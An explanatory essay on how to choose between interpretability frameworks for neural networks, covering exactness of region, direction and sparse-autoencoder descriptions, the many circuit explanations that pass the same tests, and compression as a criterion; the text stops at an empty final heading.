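# Criteria for choosing between competing interpretability frameworks

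## What it means for two descriptions of a network to be exact

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, one branch of it, studies the numbers a network computes along the way and the operations that turn one set of numbers into the next. Researchers with a copy of a network can inspect every one of these numbers. But the numbers result from training and have no labels, so researchers must decide what terms to describe the network in before they can explain it.

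An interpretability framework is a choice of basic units for explaining a network. Some researchers use individual neurons, and others use directions, regions, circuits or components of the parameters. These frameworks compete because each is based on a different view of what a network's working parts are. Yet two of them can describe the same network without error, in which case accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Researchers have proposed several other criteria but have not agreed on one.

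### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by fixed weights, adds fixed constants (biases) and hands a new list to the next layer. A chain of such steps alone would collapse into a single step of the same kind, so designers put a nonlinear function in between. The simplest in wide use is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. A neuron is one entry of the list after this function has acted on it. Its value on a given input is its activation, and the neuron is "on" when that value is above zero. With weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, a network with one layer of neurons computes

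f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Networks of this form, with one or more such layers, are called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, alternate MLP blocks with attention. Attention moves information between the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words), in proportions that depend on the text.

The possible lists of activations at one layer make up its activation space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons proved hard to interpret. For example, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) shows a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. These are candidate features, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses.

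Superposition is one explanation of such mixed neurons. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons, in directions that are not at right angles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are present, because h is then 0 and both look absent. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this failure has probability p², and the readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 99 per cent when p is one in a hundred. A linear readout recovers at most half. Rare features can therefore share space with little error, and the small networks trained for *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) learned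 arrangements of this kind once the features were rare enough. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses. Mixed neurons do not prove it, since two features at right angles also produce them if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding feature directions. Researchers train it on a layer's activations to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a large dictionary and only a few of the z's are nonzero on any one input. A circuit is a set of network components, with the connections between them, to which researchers attribute a given behaviour. To test whether a component contributes to that behaviour, they set an internal value by hand, for instance to zero or to the value it had on another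 input, then run the rest of the network as usual and see what changes.

### Adding two halves, or switching between two rules

Elhage and colleagues also used a network small enough to hold in one's head. It computes the absolute value of a number with two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The two neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). For input 3, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 0, and the output is 3. For input −2, h₁ is 0, h₂ is 2, and the output is 2.

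One description of this network lists its two hidden units. The first passes on positive inputs, the second passes on the size of negative inputs, and the output adds them. Another description divides the number line into two regions, where the output is a straight line with slope 1 for x ≥ 0 and slope −1 for x < 0. Both descriptions give the network's exact output for every input. But they differ on how the network works, since the first describes a sum of two parts that are always present, while the second describes a switch that leaves positive numbers alone and flips the sign of negative ones.

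### Same outputs, same activations, same responses

"Exact" can mean several things, the weakest of which is that a description gives the same outputs as the network. For example, the absolute-value network could be described as squaring its input and then taking the square root. This description gives the right output for every x, but it is wrong about how the network computes that output. No quantity in the network equals x², and x² alone doesn't determine which of the two neurons is on.

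A stricter standard also requires the right internal activations, but it has to allow for differences in how they are represented. As Elhage and colleagues point out, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged, although the neuron's value doubles. So two descriptions agree on activations if a fixed, reversible conversion turns the values in one into the values in the other.

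Two descriptions can match on every activation and output and still describe different mechanisms. A rival description could keep the same h₁ and h₂ but output the larger of the two instead of their sum. At least one of h₁ and h₂ is zero on every input, so the larger value always equals the sum. But if h₂ is set to 5, its value on the input −5, while the input is 3, the real network gives 3 + 5 = 8 and the rival description gives 5. Only the strictest grade of exactness, agreement under every intervention, distinguishes the two descriptions.

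No input sets the two neurons to 3 and 5 at the same time, so the disagreement is about a state that the network never enters without intervention. Someone who only wants to predict outputs may be right to ignore it. It matters for explaining the mechanism, because "adds" and "picks the larger" are different claims about how the parts combine, and the network's behavior on ordinary inputs is not evidence for one over the other.

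In the region description, two slopes over the number line fix the outputs, and a list of hidden values for each region also fixes the activations. Neither determines what happens when a researcher changes h₂ while holding x fixed. To determine that, the researcher has to draw the regions in the hidden layer's activation space. No ReLU remains between that layer and the output, so there is a single region, where the output is h₁ + h₂. Black and colleagues define regions for any run of consecutive layers, so their framework can meet the strictest standard if the researcher redraws the regions at each layer where they want to intervene.

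In real language models, a replacement can match the original's activations without responding to changes in the same way. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that are trained to predict the blocks' outputs. For the 18-layer model they studied, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Then, for one prompt at a time, they froze the attention proportions at their original values and added back the transcoders' errors, so that every activation and output matched on that prompt by construction. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later were similar in direction but not identical (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the discrepancies grew with each further layer.

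The absolute-value network shows how a substitute can produce the right outputs by a different computation. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) set many copies of the network side by side, one per input coordinate, and trained a transcoder to imitate them. On random inputs the transcoder recovered the expected ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) units. Olah then made one input, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, recur in 5 per cent of the training data. The transcoder developed an extra unit that recognised this input and produced the answer for all three coordinates at once, because training rewarded it for keeping few units active. Slightly changing one of the three coordinates therefore also moves the outputs of the other two in the transcoder, whereas each output in the original network depends only on its own coordinate. Training the transcoder to match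 these local responses as well as the outputs removed the extra unit in this example. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model of logical operations, where the transcoders replaced circuits of several steps with sums of one-step circuits and still matched the behaviour.

### Which frameworks are exact

For MLPs with ReLU, regions are. Fix which neurons are on. Each ReLU then either passes its input along or replaces it with zero, and both operations are linear, so the whole network reduces to one affine map (a linear map plus a constant). With one layer of neurons the map is

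W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. In the absolute-value network, turning on only h₁ gives slope 1, and turning on only h₂ gives slope −1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) extends the construction to any number of layers and writes each region as an intersection of half-spaces, one for each neuron. In larger networks a full list of the regions is out of reach, as *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) concedes, but that is a matter of cost and leaves the description exact.

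A network can have more than one exact description, even within this one framework. According to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021), a piecewise linear function can be divided into linear pieces in infinitely many ways; for example, one could always add a cut to the number line at x = 7. The on/off patterns of the neurons give one division. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses another, in which a region is the largest connected set on which the network acts as one affine map. These two divisions can differ, as with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x everywhere and so has two on/off patterns but only one affine piece. Here, "region" means a set of inputs or activations with the same on/off pattern.

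Attention breaks the construction because it multiplies quantities computed from the text by proportions that also depend on the text, and such products are not affine. Ma and Wolfinger (2026) recover part of it in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*. When the input is a single token, there are no other tokens to attend to, so they can decompose the layers into piecewise linear operators. With more tokens, attention moves a token's activations from one piecewise linear branch to another. They also divide the final activation space into cells, one for each vocabulary token, where that token scores highest, and propose defining a concept as a cell or a union of cells. This division is also exact, but its cells are not defined by which units are on or off. Many language models also use smooth functions instead of ReLU. For these, Black and colleagues suggest regions with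 soft boundaries, which relaxes the exact account.

Describing a network in terms of directions has an exact version and a hypothetical one, and arguments about directions often switch between the two. The exact version is a change of basis. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can apply an invertible linear map M to a word embedding (the list of numbers that stands for a word), apply its inverse to the weights that follow, and get an identical model with completely different coordinates. We can do the same in the absolute-value network by replacing h₁ and h₂ with their sum s and their difference d. On every input s equals |x| and d equals x, so the hidden layer holds the size of the number along one direction and the number itself along another. The output is s. After the intervention that set h₂ to 5 on the input 3, s and the output are both 8, as in the original coordinates.

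The description is exact only if it keeps the nonlinearity where it was. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so one has to convert back to neurons before applying it. Before the ReLU, the two neurons hold x and −x, so their sum s is 0 and their difference is 2x. Applying ReLU directly to the sum and difference would leave s at 0 for every input, which would make it a different network.

The hypothetical version holds that each feature corresponds to one direction, with the same meaning wherever in activation space it occurs. A change of basis doesn't guarantee that. Barez and colleagues treat the general idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The success of linear methods for reading and steering models supports it, but there are counterexamples such as the days of the week, which language models arrange on a circle in a plane,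 so that no single direction captures them. Black and colleagues raise a more basic problem. In a fully linear network, scaling up an activation vector only scales the output. In a ReLU network, it can push later neurons across their thresholds, and the same direction may then lead to different features downstream. Similarly, in the absolute-value network, a small step to the right along the number line raises the output if x is positive and lowers it if x is negative, so predicting the effect requires knowing the region as well as the direction.

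Sparse autoencoders are inexact by design, since their training trades accuracy against the number of active directions. Shi and colleagues collect measurements of what the autoencoders leave out. In 2024, Anthropic's dictionaries for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share falls as the dictionary grows, and a curve fitted to the results levels off near 19 per cent, though this limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes tested. Researchers deliberately leave parts of the network out of a circuit, and usually count the circuit as successful if it recovers the behaviour on a chosen set of inputs.

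Adding the reconstruction error as an extra term makes a sparse autoencoder's description of a layer exact, but it doesn't make the layer easier to understand. A printout of all the weights is exact under every intervention and doesn't explain the network either. Olah treats faithfulness to the mechanism and simplicity as separate concerns, since one mechanism can have several correct descriptions, some much easier to follow than others. Choosing among exact descriptions therefore requires other criteria. The candidates are how far a description compresses the network, whether it shortens a proof of the network's performance, how well it scores on faithfulness metrics and predicts the effects of interventions, whether it is a causal abstraction of the network, and whether it is at the right level of explanation.

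## How many explanations pass the same tests

If only one explanation of a network could pass researchers' tests, they would need no further criterion for choosing between explanations. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data leave only one possible value for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They fixed a network's behaviour and the tests an explanation must pass, then counted how many explanations passed. They used networks small enough to search more or less completely, because nobody can list every candidate explanation of a language model.

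### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The first network Méloux and colleagues studied computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They considered only explanations built from logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT, so an explanation has to state which gates the network uses and where in the network each one sits.

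Interpretability researchers look for such explanations in two ways. Some find the circuit first and then interpret it. To test this strategy, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and kept those that got every answer right. In each of these, they looked for a cut-off on each neuron's activation, counting values on one side as 1 and values on the other as 0. An interpretation passed if, with these cut-offs, every neuron behaved like a logic gate applied to the neurons feeding into it.

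Other researchers propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. For example, one algorithm for XOR is "A or B, but not both", with A OR B and NOT (A AND B) as intermediate steps. The researchers look for neurons that carry the results of those steps. To test a candidate mapping between the algorithm and neurons, they swap the neurons' values between two inputs and check whether the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps for which it does is called interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), and a mapping passed only if its IIA was 100%.

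In the XOR network, 85 subnetworks passed, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. For the second strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, with some for each algorithm, even after excluding any mapping contained in a larger one.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the search in these runs covered only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the network, and it never spread one gate over several neurons. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping.

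When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of fixed size on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. This fits the idea that a network trained on more gates has less spare capacity for alternative explanations, but even these networks had many. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has either at least 3,209 valid circuits or none.

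### Different claims or different wording

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An explanation in terms of whole layers would not conflict with one in terms of neurons, since they simplify the network differently. The count also excluded versions that merely swap the labels 0 and 1. These rules make it less likely that the large counts come from rewording the same explanation.

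The rule still allows some differences that matter little. For one circuit in a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. Two of the circuit's first-layer neurons signal "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". In one interpretation, a neuron in the next layer computes the OR of these two signals, and in another it copies the first. The second signal is never on without the first, so the OR and the copy agree on every input. They would differ only in a state that no input produces, like "adds" and "picks the larger" in the absolute-value network. If we count interpretations as the same when they give every neuron the same value on every input, the 24 reduce to six.

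The remaining six disagree about what the neurons signal, though part of that disagreement comes from describing neurons as logic gates. One first-layer neuron has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a middle value when only one is, and its highest when neither is. A low cut-off makes it a "not both" gate, and a high one makes it a "neither" gate. It would be more natural to say that the neuron counts the inputs that are 1, but a logic gate has only two output values, so an explanation made of gates has to split the three-valued count somewhere.

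Philosophers of science call a similar problem contrastive underdetermination. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes it this way: the evidence that confirms a theory may confirm other theories equally well. The usual worry is about what the philosopher Kyle Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, calls the "otherwise inaccessible workings of nature". The workings of a neural network are all accessible, but the XOR network still had thousands of explanations that passed the tests.

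Méloux and colleagues compare their result to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations. For a mass m with potential energy V(x), the Lagrangian formulation describes the state by position x and velocity v and starts from the quantity ½mv² − V(x). The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum p = mv and starts from p²/2m + V(x). Both lead to the same equation of motion, in which mass times acceleration equals −V′(x). Physicists normally regard them as one theory in two notations.

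Some philosophers deny that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are equivalent. North (2009), in *The "Structure" of Physics*, argues that the two attribute different structure to the space of possible states, and prefers the Hamiltonian version because it has less structure. Swanson and Halvorson (2012), in *On North's "The Structure of Physics"*, raise difficulties for that argument. Curiel (2011), in *Classical Mechanics Is Lagrangian; It Is Not Hamiltonian*, also denies the equivalence but favors the Lagrangian version.

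Barrett, in *Equivalent and Inequivalent Formulations of Classical Mechanics*, objects that North's implicit standard is too strict, because it would also count general relativity written with opposite sign conventions as two theories. Barrett instead asks whether the models of each theory can be translated into models of the other and back while preserving the relations between models and their empirical content. The two formulations of classical mechanics pass this test on one way of understanding them but fail it on another. Bradley (2025) adds that Barrett's proof covers only a restricted class of systems, which excludes gauge theories, and argues that the proof extends to them in a precise sense.

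The comparison with mechanics doesn't settle whether the XOR explanations are rivals. Anyone who counts explanations has to state when two of them are the same, because the count depends on it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations of a network are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They tested this standard on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 networks from each program and compared their activations, on a scale where 1 means that two programs' networks are indistinguishable by this comparison. Different sorting programs scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting programs scored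 0.01 against counting programs, so equivalence can apparently come in degrees.

### Accepting many explanations, or choosing the smallest

Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply to their argument, which is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it predicts what a network does and lets people control the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example where the pragmatic reply fails. An input X is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is A OR B, which equals X. If we delete B, the output is still right, so the circuit {A} passes the usual test. So do {B} and {A, B}. But someone who accepts {A} will expect switching off A to switch off the behaviour, and it won't, because B still carries the signal. The three explanations predict outputs on ordinary inputs equally well, but they imply different ways to control the behaviour.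 The pragmatic reply therefore works only for people who want to predict ordinary behaviour, not for those who want to change it.

Another reply is to choose the sparsest circuit. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. In the two-node example, {A} and {B} tie for smallest. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the two nodes alike, including other measures of simplicity, will also rank {A} and {B} equally. A worse problem is that the rule excludes {A, B}, the only circuit that correctly predicts what happens when someone sets either node by hand.

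### Larger networks

This study used toy networks, and the problem may disappear in real ones. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks so should show why. Several groups have since studied language models.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied the language model GPT-2 on the task that circuit researchers use most. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" and should prefer Anna to Tom as the next word. They searched for a small set of connections that does this with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both got every test sentence right but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those that appear in either. Twenty such searches found circuits that together used 7,382 connections,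 of which 11 appeared in all twenty.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core, but some of their other results point the other way. Those 11 connections alone get over 90 per cent of the sentences right, and three of them get 86.7 per cent, so the few connections the circuits share account for most of their accuracy. Deleting any one of the three from the full model hardly changes its accuracy, but deleting any two lowers it to about 31 per cent. Removing all three from the circuits already found cut their average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, little better than guessing, and new searches that could not use the three found no circuit that got more than 80 per cent right. Chen and colleagues found good circuits without them only when they split the task into its two sentence patterns and searched each separately. GPT-2 clearly has more than one circuit for this task, but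 it is much less clear that none of them is privileged.

Circuits can also look different while computing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for the task of copying a token from earlier in the text, using tokens that ranged from rare to common. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. A core shared across most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. As a check, the researchers trained small networks to follow two rules that used different components, and their method detected the difference.

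*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite. It varied seven defensible choices in how to run the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. One possible reason is that a single task can involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of one task can do badly on each other's examples, and it suggests grouping examples by how the model processes them before looking for circuits. The two sentence patterns in GPT-2 may be an example. Researchers with two different circuits can at least test each on the inputs used to find the other before treating them as competing explanations.

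Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, returned to exhaustive search on a small scale. Three small language models answered two-step questions. One question, whose answer is Scar, required first working out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Overwriting 12 chosen neurons with their values from the first-step question usually made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model was unsure of its answer and in 4 of 13 where it was confident, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

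### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate. *The Dead Salmons* collects many similar reports. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons, they found apparently significant brain activity.

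The paper's own experiments use probes, simple models trained to read some property off a network's activations. Probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than chance at every layer. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from them. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. When probes predicted the locations of places from the language model Pythia-160M, the last layers of the trained model clearly outperformed versions with random layers on top of the original word embeddings, but the embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates. A probe that beats chance shows that the information is present, but much of that information may already have been in the input words.

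Causal tests also need good comparisons. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal cut a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while removing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from a question about a different country's capital also did almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular country.

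*The Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers treat interpretability as statistical inference. They would declare which questions about the network an explanation should answer and how much weight each gets (μ), which explanations are admissible (ℰ), and how to measure error (D). The score of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

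The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest score, apart from differences that the researchers agreed in advance to ignore. If several explanations tie, the researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method returned. They should also report the uncertainty and compare the result with those from randomised networks. None of this determines which questions they should ask. A researcher could still choose μ and ℰ so that a favourite explanation scores lowest, but readers would be able to see that choice.

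One of the scheme's two ways to reduce ties is to admit fewer explanations. This helps most with methods that only fit activations, such as sparse autoencoders. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different directions. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the directions that recur carry most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction, and that the others are individually unstable but together span subspaces that do recur.

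*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that even a fixed dictionary can allow more than one sparse description of the same activation. Suppose a dictionary in the plane contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1). The activation (2, 1) is twice the first direction plus the second, and it is also the first plus the diagonal. Both descriptions are exact and use two directions. The paper shows that descriptions become nearly unique if the directions occur in varied enough combinations and if, roughly, the directions used on any two observed inputs, taken together, are close to right angles to one another. The paper's modified autoencoders were more stable from one training run to the next and reconstructed activations better. Such stability is necessary for finding the features a network uses, but it doesn't guarantee that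 the autoencoder has found them.

The other way is to ask more questions, which helps when a network has several sufficient pathways. In the two-node example, suppose we also set A to 1. The network then outputs 1 whatever X is, but {B} predicts that the output will still equal X, which is wrong when X is 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, leaving only {A, B}. Adding questions can never enlarge the set of explanations that match the network exactly on all of them. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that when a search on GPT-2 had to match the model's full distribution over next words, and not just choose the right name, the lowest overlap between circuits from different runs rose from 6.4 to 34 per cent.

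Many explanations may still pass even with more tests, since all 159 mappings in the XOR network passed every swap that IIA requires. It is obvious which interventions to add in the two-node example, but in a large network some redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish them.

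## Compression as a criterion

An exact description, such as a printout of a network's weights, can be too long to explain much. The minimum description length principle uses length to choose between explanations. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states it broadly as the idea that the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of that data. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978, and statisticians use it to choose between models.

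### Bits for the explanation and bits for its errors

An explanation can be short because it leaves things out, so the principle also charges for whatever the explanation gets wrong. In its simplest form, it selects the explanation E with the smallest total

L(E) + L(data given E),

where L is a length in bits. L(E) is the cost of stating the explanation, and L(data given E) is the cost of stating the data to someone who already has the explanation. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) presents this sum as a mathematical version of Occam's razor, because it trades an explanation's complexity against its fit.

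Suppose a network answers yes or no to 1,000 questions. Stating its answers without an explanation takes 1,000 bits. One explanation takes 100 bits to state and is wrong about 50 answers. Identifying each wrong answer takes about 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the total is about 600 bits. Another explanation takes 400 bits to state but is wrong about only five answers, so its total is about 450 bits. Under the principle, the longer explanation is better here because it takes 300 more bits to state but saves about 450 bits of corrections.

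For a neural network, "the data" could be its outputs, its activations or its responses to interventions, so researchers have to choose which to compress. An exact description makes no errors over the range it covers, which leaves only L(E), so compression is a natural way to choose between exact descriptions.

### Twenty units or 1,024 regions

We can extend the absolute-value network to ten inputs:

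f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₁₀|.

This network has 20 hidden units, ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ) for each of the ten inputs, and its output is their sum. Listing the units requires stating which input each one reads (3.3 bits) and with which sign (1 bit), for a total of about 86 bits.

For the region description, each input can be positive or negative, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, ignoring inputs that are exactly 0. In each region the output has ten slopes, each +1 or −1. For example, where only x₃ is negative, the slope for x₃ is −1 and the other nine are +1. The full table has 10,240 slopes, which take one bit each. With 20 inputs, there would be 40 units but more than a million regions.

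This does not settle the matter in favour of units, because a table is a wasteful way to describe the regions. All ten slopes in a region are given by W₂DW₁, where D records which neurons are on, so someone who has W₁ and W₂ can work out any row of the table from its on/off pattern. W₁ and W₂ are the list of 20 units, so compressing the region description produces the unit description. Compression is therefore a reason not to write out the regions one by one, but it gives no reason to deny that the network switches between linear maps.

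In other cases regions give the shorter description. One neuron in the XOR network counted how many of the two inputs were 1. The output is 1 if this count lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and 0 otherwise, so a short list of intervals describes it exactly. Giving the count's direction the same meaning everywhere, so that a higher count always pushes the output the same way, doesn't shorten the description. If the four input pairs are equally likely, the best straight-line prediction of the output from the count is a constant one half, and each answer still takes a full bit to specify. With ten inputs and an output of 1 for odd counts, five intervals describe the output exactly, while the best straight line is again flat.

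A description in units also handles the XOR case. If c is the count, ReLU(c) − 2ReLU(c − 1) equals 0, 1 and 0 for counts of 0, 1 and 2. But the stronger hypothesis, that one direction has one meaning throughout activation space, fails.

### Counting parts, counting bits and finding the shortest program

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of an explanation's simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation. Conciseness is its description length in bits, relative to a background theory that the reader already has. Complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. The paper treats simplicity as one of several virtues of an explanation and notes that these measures may rank explanations differently.

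Parsimony is the easiest measure to compute but the crudest, because a very complicated entity counts the same as a simple one. An explanation that treats the whole network as a single entity would therefore get the best possible score.

Conciseness and complexity can also rank descriptions differently. Suppose training has given each unit in the ten-input network an arbitrary scale, with a weight of a into the unit and 1/a out of it, which leaves the outputs unchanged. Stating 20 scales at 32 bits each adds 640 bits to the list of units, bringing it to about 726. The region table still takes 10,240 bits, so the list has fewer entities and fewer bits. But a program of about 40 characters, or 320 bits, can print the table by counting from 0 to 1,023 in binary and reading each 1 as a slope of +1 and each 0 as a slope of −1. No program much shorter than 640 bits can print 20 arbitrary scales,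 so the table has the shorter program. Part of its advantage is that it covers only the outputs, whereas the scales describe the hidden activations, so a fair comparison has to hold both descriptions to the same standard of exactness.

The shortest program is also impractical as a criterion. No general procedure can find it, and it may run too slowly to be useful as an explanation. Its length also barely distinguishes between exact frameworks. If one short program converts unit lists into region tables and another converts them back, the shortest programs for the two descriptions can differ in length only by about the length of a converter. The disagreement above depended on the scales, which nobody can recover from the table. Researchers have therefore mostly counted bits in a fixed format.

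### Sparse autoencoders scored in bits

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by its reconstruction error and its sparsity, meaning the number of directions that are active at once. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to replace sparsity with description length. They imagine someone who wants to send a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary of directions once and then, for each token, states which directions are active and how strongly. With L₀ active directions from a dictionary of D, and B bits for each strength, a token costs at most about

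L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits.

An existing autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 had about 65 of its 25,000 directions active per token. Identifying those directions and giving each one's strength at 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 raw activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because the autoencoder captures only 93 per cent of the variance.

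The sparsest possible dictionary has a separate entry for every activation that could occur, so only one entry is active at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the autoencoder's texts were 128 tokens long, so the index of an entry takes 1,999 bits and the formula gives 2,006 in total. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the formula's two terms instead of adding them. By either figure, the sparsest description is longer than the autoencoder's.

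These figures leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which are negligible for an ordinary autoencoder when spread over a large dataset. But a dictionary could have one entry for each activation in a dataset of, say, a billion tokens. An index would then take only 30 bits, far fewer than 1,405, but each entry would add 5,376 bits to the dictionary. Without L(E), memorising the data would look like the best explanation.

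Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The narrow ones learned small fragments of digits, and the widest learned something close to whole training images. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

Description length also bears on feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Some dictionaries for language models have dozens of directions for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues study the simplest case, with two features A and B that are each either present or absent. A dictionary can have one direction for each, or it can split them into three: "only A", "only B" and "both". If a direction is active with probability p, stating whether it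 is active takes on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The table applies this formula to features that each occur 10 per cent of the time.

| A and B occur together | Directions | Average number active | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of the time (independent) | only A, only B, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9% of the time | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
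| 9% of the time | only A, only B, both | 0.11 | 0.598 |

Sparsity favours splitting in either case, but description length favours it only when A and B usually occur together, which is when "both" is a useful category.

However, this result depends on coding each direction separately. A code for whole combinations would need 0.938 bits in the independent case and 0.595 in the other, whichever dictionary it used. Ayonrinde and colleagues code directions separately because people should be able to understand each feature without knowing which others are active, a requirement they call independent additivity. Without it, the ideal explanation might be something like a zip file, which is short but unreadable. Their criterion is therefore compression within a format that people can read, and the choice of format partly determines the result.

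### Compressing the parameters

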